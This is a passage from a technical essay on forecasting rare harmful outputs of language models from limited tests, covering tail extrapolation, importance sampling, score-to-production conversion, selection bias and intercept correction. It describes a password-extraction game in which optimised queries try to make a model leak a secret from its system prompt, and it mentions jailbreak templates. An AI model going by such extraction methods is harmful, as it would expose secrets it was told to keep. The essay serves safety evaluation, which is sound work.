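In an invented example, 1 in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For 100,000 queries, Q(n) is −1.41 and p is 1.7%. As the number of queries rises from 100 to 100,000 in tenfold steps, the probability goes from 10^−6 to 10^−4 to 10^−2.67 to 10^−1.78, so the exponent shrinks by a third at each step. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no failures, but the worst of 100,000 live queries would fail about once in 60 attempts.

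The worst query is only part of the risk, because many small probabilities can add up. If each of n queries gets one response, and query i has probability pᵢ of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). For queries drawn at random from traffic with a failure rate of r, this averages 1 − (1 − r)^n, so forecasting it amounts to forecasting r. Jones and colleagues make this forecast by drawing simulated queries, with probabilities taken from the test for ordinary queries and from the fitted line for extreme ones.

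In their main experiment, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measured how likely Anthropic's models were to give a particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

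| Quantity forecast | Top-ten line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. For the worst query, they report that 72% were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer can use the method to estimate roughly how fast risk grows with use, but a single forecast may be badly wrong.

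Most of these tests used the probability of one specific answer, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion live ones would require six.

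### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst of n queries were too low 34% of the time, which they compare with the 50% expected of an unbiased method. However, even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because each query has a 1/n chance of exceeding Q(n) and the probability that at least one of n queries does so is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. The 34% rate therefore suggests a clear tendency to over-predict.

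Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain this tendency by splitting the error in the highest score:

forecast − outcome = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term comes from chance variation in the highest scores. Apart from a scale factor, it depends only on how many scores the line uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test. Its average is positive for nearly any choice a developer would make, so the typical forecast is too high. The curvature term arises because real tails bend away from the line. The forecast is too high if high scores thin out faster than the line implies, and too low if they thin out more slowly. The occupancy term applies when live use contains a rare, high-risk kind of query that happens to be absent from the test. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, so the forecast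 is too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with a password game. The model's system prompt contains a secret one-word password and an instruction never to reveal it, and each query is an attempt to extract it. Queries that a computer search had optimised to succeed made up 0.32% of the total. A random test of 44 queries contains none of them about 87% of the time, while the remaining 891 queries almost always include at least one. The forecasts for the untrained model had an average squared error of 3.08, measured in orders of magnitude, or a typical error of about 57x.

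The forecasts were much worse when the test and the deployment set used different families of prompts. The test contained only the mildest family, which never had more than a 0.7% chance of extracting the password. The deployment set contained the other four families, including the optimised queries, which had a better than even chance for 25 of the 40 passwords. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases, and the typical error rose to a factor of about 5,000. A larger test drawn from the mild family wouldn't have helped, because it would still have contained none of the queries that caused the failures.

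The paper's abstract describes over-prediction as favourable to safety. A revised version warns that this bias is not a reliable safety margin because its size depends on the shape of the tail. Results on real prompts support the warning. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual figure was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend with model size.

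### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum also propose changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast. Their method, forecastability training, repeatedly splits a set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set. It makes a forecast from the test set, compares that forecast with the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared error.

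A model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In an early version of the password game, training reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak on new passwords rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore blocked the parts of each adjustment that were meant to raise a query's risk. With this restriction and an improved training procedure, the squared error fell from 3.08 to 0.07, which reduced the typical error from a factor of 57 to a factor of 1.8. The worst leak probability also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary training against leaks reduced the risk by a similar amount but improved the squared error less than sixfold.

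Training against a score can make the score less meaningful. The score in the password game covers only the first word of a reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later in the reply. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies in a harder version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 and the trained model in none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 37 per 100,000 on the trained model's leak rate, but the real bound is higher because the replies came in groups of four from the same prompt.

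The first attempts with real prompts failed because, after training on toxic WildChat prompts, the models replied mostly with asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore don't count the improved forecasts as evidence. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on such prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

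Training also reduced the error by a factor of about 59 when the prompt families differed. But the training used examples of the families that would appear in deployment. A developer who has such examples could also put them in the test. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with a family that nobody expected.

### Sampling rare responses on purpose

The tail method needs an elicitation probability for each query, and direct sampling is expensive when that probability is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling of outputs. They sample responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each response to correct for the alteration. The weights apply to responses to a fixed query, unlike the earlier weights for the mix of inputs. For k responses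 yᵢ to a query x,

estimated a(x) = (1/k) Σ [P(yᵢ | x) / A(yᵢ | x)] · hᵢ

where P is the probability that the original model writes the response, A is the probability that the altered model writes it, and hᵢ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives the same answers once in ten. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.001. A sample of 500 responses from the altered model contains about 50 harmful answers, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 1 in 10,000. With 500 responses from the original model, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

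Angell and colleagues made the altered models by shifting the internal activity of five open models towards unsafe answers. They kept the altered versions close to the originals to avoid extreme weights. On 313 harmful requests, the estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for probabilities far below 1 in 10,000.

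Testing a single response per request can also miss requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely response. When they drew 10,000 ordinary samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was 1.4 in 10 million with the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording, 10,000 times as high. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such gaps somewhat, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

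If people used all 26 wordings equally often and the other 24 were as safe as the original, the average failure rate for this request would be 5.4 per 100,000. Testing only the original wording would underestimate that rate by a factor of almost 400, however precise the measurement.

Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the second group also appeared in the first, worded differently. The test shows that the method can handle new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than handling new requests.

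Importance sampling can fail without warning if the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's failures. Suppose that half of the failures in the earlier example are of a second kind, which the altered model produces only once in a million times. A sample of 500 will nearly always contain none of them, and the estimate will be half the true value. About once in 2,000 samples, one of them will appear with a weight of 50, and the estimate will be 1,000 times too high. The method is unbiased, but a developer who runs it once will probably get a stable estimate that is too low.

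In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training the altered model to produce the event more often while monitoring how uneven the weights become. Their method needs no examples of the failure to start from, unlike Angell and colleagues' method. They tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, such as particular words appearing in the output, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The two models were small, and it is unclear how well the method would work for harmful behaviour in a large one.

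A developer who only wants a guaranteed minimum can avoid using the weights. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses to a prompt and add up the probabilities that the original model assigns them. The search can miss responses but never counts one twice, so the sum can't exceed the true probability of a harmful response, as long as the grader is right.

### What the test inputs must contain

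Sampling outputs gives a precise a(x) for each tested query, but the production rate also depends on how common each query is in live use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method turns random numbers into prompts and estimates the probability of an extreme response in stages. For example, to estimate how often a model gives extremely long replies, it selects the prompts that got the longest tenth of replies, makes small changes to them, selects the longest tenth of the new replies, and repeats. If three stages each keep a tenth and 20% of the final replies exceed the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000.

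Eshra and colleagues applied this to 12 models, including GPT-5.4, and needed as few as 200 responses for an estimate. But the probabilities changed substantially when they used a different source of random prompts. They say the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but are not estimates of how often people will encounter the behaviour.

A test sample that resembles live traffic on average may still differ too much in the tail to forecast rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. A kind of query that makes up one in a million has almost no effect on an average, but it can determine the worst outcome among 10 million queries.

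By the rule of three, a developer needs at least 3/s random queries to have a 95% chance of including one of a kind that makes up a share s of traffic. For a kind that makes up 1 in 100,000 queries, that is 300,000 queries. If half the queries of this kind lead to a failure, they add 0.5 failures per 100,000 responses to the production rate, or 5,000 in a billion. One example is enough to reveal the problem, but fitting a line to the top ten scores requires several examples to show how the tail behaves.

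Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from the parts of real traffic where failures are likely, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This would reduce the number of responses needed, provided that the developer knows which parts those are and how common they are. Williams and colleagues also warn that this method would not be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't trigger.

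## Converting test scores into expected production rates

A developer that has already released several models has a test score and a production rate for each of them. If the two are correlated, the developer can fit a line to these pairs and use it to convert a new model's test score into an expected production rate. This can work even if the test prompts don't resemble real use, as long as models that fail more often on the test also fail more often in production, by a consistent factor.

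This is how Williams and colleagues converted the Challenging Prompts scores that they compared with deployment simulation. They fitted a separate line for each category of disallowed content:

log(production rate) = slope × log(test rate) + intercept

The test rate is the share of Challenging Prompts that got an unsafe response. With a slope of 1, doubling the test rate doubles the expected production rate. With a slope of 0.5, doubling the test rate multiplies the expected production rate by about 1.4, and with a slope of 0 it has no effect. The researchers fitted the slope and intercept by least squares to data from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

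### Three points and two coefficients

For sexual content, the published figures are:

| | Test rate | Production rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 (unknown at the time of the forecast) |

Among the three earlier models, the one with the highest test rate had the lowest production rate. The fitted slope is therefore negative, at −0.96, and the line is roughly

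production rate = 332 / (test rate in per cent)^0.96

For GPT-5.4's test rate of 6.7%, the line gives a production rate of about 54 per 100,000, half the actual rate. The test and production rates had both risen since GPT-5.2, whereas on the line one falls as the other rises.

The quality of the fit didn't indicate a problem, because the line accounts for 97% of the variation in the logarithms of the three production rates. But a line has two coefficients, so three points leave only one degree of freedom for checking it. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about 29% of the time.

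Standard prediction intervals for these forecasts are wide. With one degree of freedom, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the forecast, compared with about 2 in a large sample. The interval for sexual content runs from roughly 20 to 150 per 100,000. For violence, where the points lie further from the line, the interval runs from about 0.03 to more than 4,000 per 100,000.

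The next table gives all nine forecasts per 100,000 responses, with slopes calculated from the published rates.

| | Slope | GPT-5.4 test rate | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.40 | 16.9% | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.1x |
| Self-harm | 0.14 | 1.3% | 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.2x |
| Harassment | 0.43 | 21.0% | 47.6 | 63.4 | 1.3x |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.60 | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 1.5x |
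| Sexual content involving minors | 0.36 | 3.4% | 6.6 | 12.3 | 1.9x |
| Sexual content | −0.96 | 6.7% | 53.9 | 110.2 | 2.0x |
| Hate | 0.16 | 5.7% | 18.6 | 39.0 | 2.1x |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.80 | 0.0% | 0.7 | 11.4 | 16x |
| Extremism | undefined | 0.0% | 0.1 | 4.6 | about 50x |

The median error is 1.9x, whereas a persistence forecast would have had a median error of 1.4x and a worst error of 5x in the same categories. Even for violence, where the forecast was good, the test contributed little. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had the same test rate, 9.1%, but production rates of 7.7 and 11.4. Repeating GPT-5.2's production rate would have been off by only 1.2x.

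### Test scores of zero

The two worst forecasts come from test scores of zero, which have no logarithm. The researchers replaced each zero with the Jeffreys estimate, which for a score of zero depends only on the number of responses.

For non-violent wrongdoing, the earlier models failed on 7.7% to 16.3% of the prompts. A forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 implies that GPT-5.4's smoothed test rate was about 0.16%, which corresponds to no failures in roughly 300 responses. That rate is about one-fiftieth of the lowest score used to fit the line. A single failure would have raised the forecast to 1.7 per 100,000, and no failures in twice as many responses would have lowered it to 0.4.

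In the extremism category, all three earlier models also scored zero, although their production rates ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. If their smoothed scores were identical, the three points would lie on a vertical line, and infinitely many regression lines would fit them equally well. For a new model with the same score, all of those lines would forecast the geometric mean of the past production rates, about 0.5. The published forecast was 0.1, so the smoothed scores probably differed slightly because OpenAI had graded different numbers of responses. In that case, the apparent trend would reflect the size of the tests rather than the models' behavior.

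A harder test can restore some variation in scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, found that 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request in one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When the audit averaged scores over three published jailbreak templates, no model had a perfect score.

A developer can also estimate fewer coefficients. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends weighting a benchmark's failure rate by how common the category is in real use. If a model fails on 1% of the prompts in a category, the forecast is 1 failure per 100,000 requests when the category makes up 1 in 1,000 requests, and 10 per 100,000 when it makes up 1 in 100. On a logarithmic scale this is a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept equal to the logarithm of the category's share, so the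 developer doesn't need past releases to fit it. This works only if the test prompts are typical of the live requests in their category.

The Challenging Prompts are not typical. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI says it introduced them to keep measuring progress because models had nearly saturated its earlier tests. A developer could still fix the slope at 1 and use past releases to estimate only the intercept. For sexual content, this would have forecast 89 per 100,000, an error of 1.2x. For self-harm, it would have forecast 1.2 per 100,000, an error of about 3x, compared with 1.2x for the fitted slope.

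### Accuracy on the line

Converting one score into another has much stronger support in image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on one set of images and tested each model twice, first on new images from the same source and then on images from a different source. Their experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks. When they plotted accuracy on the second test against accuracy on the first, in many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

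For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a re-created test set. For 162 models that classified satellite images, it explained 98.4%, even though the shifted images came from later years and the score counted only the worst region. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted images, but by a predictable amount. Training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the line.

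The lines are straight only on a suitable scale. Miller and colleagues used the probit, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. They also found that the logit of a rate r, log(r / (1 − r)), works well. When r is the rate of a rare failure, the logit is almost equal to log r, so the safety fit has nearly the same form as theirs.

To explain the pattern, they analysed a simple case with two classes of data, each normally distributed around its own centre. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. With many dimensions, a linear classifier's accuracies then satisfy approximately

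Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α / γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on the original data will have 91.9% on the shifted data, and one with 84.1% will have 75.8%. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. Miller and colleagues point out that if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the relation can be far from linear. The Challenging Prompts, chosen from earlier models' failures, are closer to the adversarial case.

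### When the relation breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from 50% (chance level) to 95% at a new one. For wildlife photographs, models first trained on a large general image collection followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife. A new training method could likewise put a language model on a different line from its predecessors, even if the old line fitted them well.

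On some data, the relation reverses. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real cases in which models with higher accuracy on the original data had lower accuracy on the shifted data. Anyone who selected models by their original scores would have missed the ones that performed best on the shifted data. According to Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause such a reversal. A reversal can also occur when a model relies on a shortcut, such as recognising an animal by the daylight in the photograph.

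A line that fits well overall can also hide a reversal in part of the data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups of shifted examples on which models that scored higher on the original data did worse. Across models, accuracy on the original chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted ones, but −0.60 with accuracy on a subset of about three-quarters of the shifted ones. For online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the correlation was negative on about half of the shifted examples.

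The search was designed to find negative correlations, so these subsets don't show what a developer would encounter by chance. But the researchers also tested the subsets on models not used in the search, and random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. In the X-ray subset, models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain chest conditions. A developer could therefore find that total misbehaviour moves with the test score while one kind moves in the opposite direction.

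*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the straight-line relationship between accuracy on the original test distribution and accuracy under shift to the choice of benchmarks, which often leave out the shifts that would make a shortcut fail. If so, the line is weakest as evidence when real-world use includes those shifts, which is also when a forecaster most needs it.

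These studies also had far more models than any safety forecaster has. The safety fit uses three models, whereas Salaudeen and colleagues kept adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 610 models on one dataset and 1,010 on another.

Relations among safety measures have proved unstable even in much larger samples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation between capability and misalignment of −0.45 in an original group of 21 models and +0.07 in 19 models added later. Within those 19, the correlation was +0.54 for the first six and +0.01 for the other 13.

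### Picking the safest-scoring model

We have so far treated the new model's test score as a fair measurement of how the model does on the test. It is not one if the developer used the same test to choose that model from several candidates.

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 100,000 responses each and releases the one with the fewest failures. If all ten have the same true rate of 20 failures per 100,000, their counts will still vary by chance, and the lowest will average about 13. The developer will expect about 13 failures per 100,000 responses and get about 20, even if the test matches live use perfectly. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

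*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured a related cost on safety data. Its main dataset came from HELM Safety, a public benchmark, and contained the responses of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. A response counted as harmful if either of two graders flagged it. Bhatti and Vaddina divided the requests into five groups, chose the safest model on four of them, and measured its harm rate on the fifth. The selection cost is the difference between that rate and the lowest rate any candidate had on the fifth group, which a developer could know only in hindsight.

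When they divided the requests at random, the cost was between 0.3 and 3.0 percentage points, depending on the number of candidates. When they kept whole categories together, so that the fifth group contained only unfamiliar kinds of request, the cost was much higher:

| Candidates | Lowest rate in hindsight | Rate of the model chosen in advance | Selection cost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
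| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 9.7 |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 11.3 |

Among all 44 candidates, at least one had a perfect score on every unfamiliar group, but the model chosen in advance gave harmful responses to one request in nine.

Bhatti and Vaddina split the expected cost into two parts, optimism and regret. Optimism is the luck in the winning score, as in the example of the ten identical versions. Regret is the extra harm from choosing a model that is not really the safest on the new requests. With k candidates and n test requests, optimism is at most

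√(ln k / 2n)

For 44 models and about 79 requests per group, this limit is 15.5 percentage points. It is of little use for rare failures because, with ten candidates and 100,000 responses, the limit on optimism is 340 per 100,000, while the optimism in the example above was about 7 per 100,000. The limit on regret contains a similar term plus 2Δ, where Δ is the largest change in any candidate's harm rate between the old requests and the new ones.

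A developer can remove the optimism by testing the chosen model again on fresh responses and using only the second score. Retesting does not reduce regret, which depends on how well results on the old requests predict which model is safest on the new ones. In comparisons of two models, the safer-looking one was the wrong choice 6% of the time when the requests were divided at random, with an average regret of 4 percentage points. With unfamiliar categories, it was wrong 21% of the time, with an average regret of 20 points.

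The size of the effect varies a lot. With 44 candidates and unfamiliar categories, the effect was 11.3 points when a flag from either grader counted, but 1.2 points when only one of the graders was used. On AIR-Bench, which is larger (87 models and 5,694 prompts), the effect for pairs of models was 0.5 points with unfamiliar categories and 0.02 with a random split. Bhatti and Vaddina had predicted at least 2 points. They also tested seven safety datasets under rules fixed in advance, and only three met their main criterion for a larger effect under shift.

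A low harm score can also come with more refusals of harmless requests, which the test doesn't measure. The safest-scoring of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

Some of the optimism may cancel out if the forecaster uses a fitted line. If the developer chose its past releases with the same test and from about as many candidates, their scores were also too low, and the line's intercept already compensates for part of this. But if the developer used to compare five candidates and now compares 50, the winning score will be lower through luck alone, and a line with a positive slope will produce a forecast that is too low.

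## Correcting the intercept after a structural break

A line that converts test scores into production rates can become wrong for every category at once. Suppose a new default setting doubles all the production rates while the test scores stay the same. On a logarithmic scale, the line's slope is still right but its intercept is too low by log 2, so every forecast will be half the outcome until the developer changes the line. Economists often handle this with intercept correction, which means measuring how far recent forecasts missed and adding that amount to the next one.

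The method needs only past forecasts and outcomes, so a developer can apply it to deployment simulation as easily as to a fitted line. For safety rates, adding the error on the logarithmic scale usually makes sense. If the last forecast was 20 per 100,000 and the outcome was 30, the developer multiplies the next forecast by 1.5. A correction can't help with a break that happens after the forecast origin, because no past error reflects it.

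### Why a wrong model can still forecast well

Much of the theory comes from the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) list seven main sources of forecast error, including wrong formulas, poor estimates and inaccurate data. They call unanticipated location shifts (breaks that move the average level of a series) the "key culprit" when forecasts do worse than expected from their past record.

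An invented example shows why a wrong formula usually does less damage. Suppose that a chatbot's weekly rate of some misbehaviour, per 100,000 responses, is

rate = 10 + 2 × (z − 5) + noise

where z is the percentage of responses that involve a payment, which averages 5. The developer has never thought of payments and forecasts 10 every week. In a week with z = 7 the rate will be about 14, and in a week with z = 3 it will be about 6. The model is wrong, but its errors average zero and are no larger than the developer is used to.

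Suppose payments become riskier, so the 2 in the formula becomes 4. The errors grow, but they still average zero as long as z averages 5. If instead the 2 stays the same but people make more payments, so that the average of z rises from 5 to 10, the average rate rises to 20 and the developer's forecasts stay 10 too low on average. Knowing the formula would have prevented this failure, but it would not have helped if the constant had risen from 10 to 20 for some other reason.

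Many economic models also assume that a series tends to return to a long-run level estimated from past data. After a location shift, these models keep forecasting a return to the old level, as if the shift were temporary.

Clements and Hendry point out that whether a change counts as a break depends on the model as well as the world. In the earlier example of chat and tool use, the failure rate rose from 19 to 46 per 100,000 when tool use went from 10% to 40% of traffic. A developer who forecasts from the overall rate will see a location shift, but one who forecasts each category separately and weights the results by the current mix will see no break, because the rates within the categories stayed the same. Modeling the cause of a shift is better than correcting for it, but that requires knowing the cause.

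### When a correction pays

Let d be the size of the shift and s² the variance of the noise in each forecast error. After the break, each error (outcome minus forecast) is d plus noise. Without a correction, the expected squared error of the next forecast is

d² + s²

If the developer adds the average of the last k errors, all from after the break, the d cancels. But the average contains noise of its own, with variance s²/k if the errors are independent. The expected squared error becomes

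s² + s²/k = s²(1 + 1/k)

The correction therefore pays only if d² is greater than s²/k, or

|d| > s / √k

Suppose that s is 4 per 100,000. The table gives the expected squared error for a large and a small shift.

| | Shift of 10 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 116 | 25 |
| Correction by the last error | 32 | 32 |
| Correction by the average of four errors | 20 | 20 |

Either correction is far better than none after the large shift. After the small one, correcting by a single error makes the forecast worse, because that error contains more noise than shift. Averaging four errors lowers the threshold for a useful correction from 4 to 2, so correcting helps after the small shift too. A longer average is less noisy, but it corrects too little if some of the errors date from before the break.

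If nothing has changed, d is zero and the correction adds noise but no bias. A developer who always corrects by the latest error will then have twice the expected squared error of one who never corrects.

### Forecasting several periods ahead

A developer who forecasts several weeks ahead must also decide how long to keep applying the correction. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) compares several rules. A constant correction adds the latest error to the model's equation at every step. A one-step correction adds it only at the first step, and a fading correction adds less of it at each successive step.

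Suppose that a misbehaviour rate follows

this week's rate = 5 + 0.5 × last week's rate + noise

so that it averages 10. A change to the product then raises the 5 to 10, which raises the long-run average to 20. Ignoring the noise, the rate is 15 in the first week after the change. The model had forecast 10, so its error is 5. The table shows what happens next if the developer forecasts from that week, with a fading correction that halves at each step.

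| Weeks ahead | Actual rate | No correction | Constant | One-step | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 | 14.4 |

The uncorrected model predicts a return to 10. The constant correction matches the actual rate exactly. The effect of the one-step correction soon fades because the model still moves the forecast back towards the old average. But if the error of 5 was a chance fluctuation in an unchanged product, the rate would follow the "no correction" column, and the constant correction would be 5 too high after one week and almost 9 too high after three.

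Clements and Hendry prove that the constant correction removes all the bias if the intercept has changed once, before the forecast, and nothing else has changed. If the shift is large enough, the correction also has the smallest expected squared error of the rules they compare. However, it more than doubles the variance of forecasts beyond the first step. A forecaster who isn't sure whether the change will last can use a fading correction as a compromise.

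### Britain after 1979 and after 2008

Clements and Hendry tested the corrections on British wages, prices and unemployment. Their main model, estimated on data up to the end of 1979, included a long-run relationship among the three. That relationship seems to have changed in the 1980s, after a recession and the Thatcher government's new economic policies, but the model kept adjusting its forecasts towards the old one. It overpredicted quarterly wage growth by about 0.8 percentage points on average, when actual growth averaged about 2%.

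A simpler model that predicted only changes and ignored the long-run relationship had about half this bias. It fit the data before 1980 less well, but its forecasts did not revert to the old equilibrium. A persistence forecast of a safety rate has the same advantage because it starts from the latest observed level.

The next table shows the errors, as approximate percentages, in forecasts of the wage level eight quarters ahead. A negative average means the forecasts were too high. The last column is the root-mean-square error, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

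| | Average error | Standard deviation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, no correction | −6.8 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Constant correction, last error | −2.5 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Constant correction, average of four errors | −3.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| One-step correction, last error | −6.5 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| Model of changes only | −4.6 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Correcting by the last error removed most of the bias but nearly doubled the standard deviation, so the total error rose slightly. Correcting by the average of four errors removed almost as much bias and added little to the standard deviation. The one-step correction had almost no effect on forecasts this far ahead. Over all three series together, a constant correction based on four errors made the main model more accurate than the model of changes for forecasts up to ten quarters ahead.

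These results come from one historical episode. The 46 forecasts behind each row overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 46 separate breaks would.

The recession that began in 2008 is another example. The models that most closely fitted the data up to 2007 made very large errors in forecasting UK output growth from early 2008 to mid-2011. With an intercept correction, the same models avoided significant forecast failure, although their margins of uncertainty were wider. Corrected autoregressions, which predict a series from its own past values, gave the most accurate forecasts of annual growth.

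UK output fell by 6% in 2008 and 2009, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and ordinary models forecast it well. Intercept corrections did not improve the unemployment forecasts and made those for 2010 worse. So even in a deep recession, one series had a location shift while another did not. A developer can expect the same of safety rates, so it is risky to correct every category whenever one moves.

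### Detecting a break in early traffic

Economists usually look for breaks in data they already have. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the methods. In the simplest case, the researcher tries each possible break date, fits one average to the data before it and another to the data after it, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. These methods are useful for cleaning up a developer's records, but the standard versions require a minimum amount of data on each side of the break, so they can't find a break that happened last week.

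A developer watching a new release needs an alarm instead. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form:

alarm time = the first t at which W(t) > b

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* defines W(t) as a statistic calculated from the data up to time t and b as a limit chosen to control false alarms.

The simplest statistic for a safety rate is the number of flagged responses. Suppose a developer forecasts 10 per 100,000 and grades 100,000 responses in the first week after release. If the forecast is right, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and an alarm set to go off at 16 or more flagged responses has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, the alarm has an 84% chance of going off that week.

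The alarm is much less reliable at detecting an increase when the developer grades fewer responses. With only 20,000, the expected count is 2, and the alarm has to sound at 5 events to keep the false-alarm rate near 5%. It will then detect a doubling of the rate only 37% of the time.

#### Three reasons for extra false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to one category in one week. Over ten independent weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with 20 categories there would be about one false alarm every week. A sequential alarm avoids the increase over repeated weeks by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, but it is usually slower to detect a real break.

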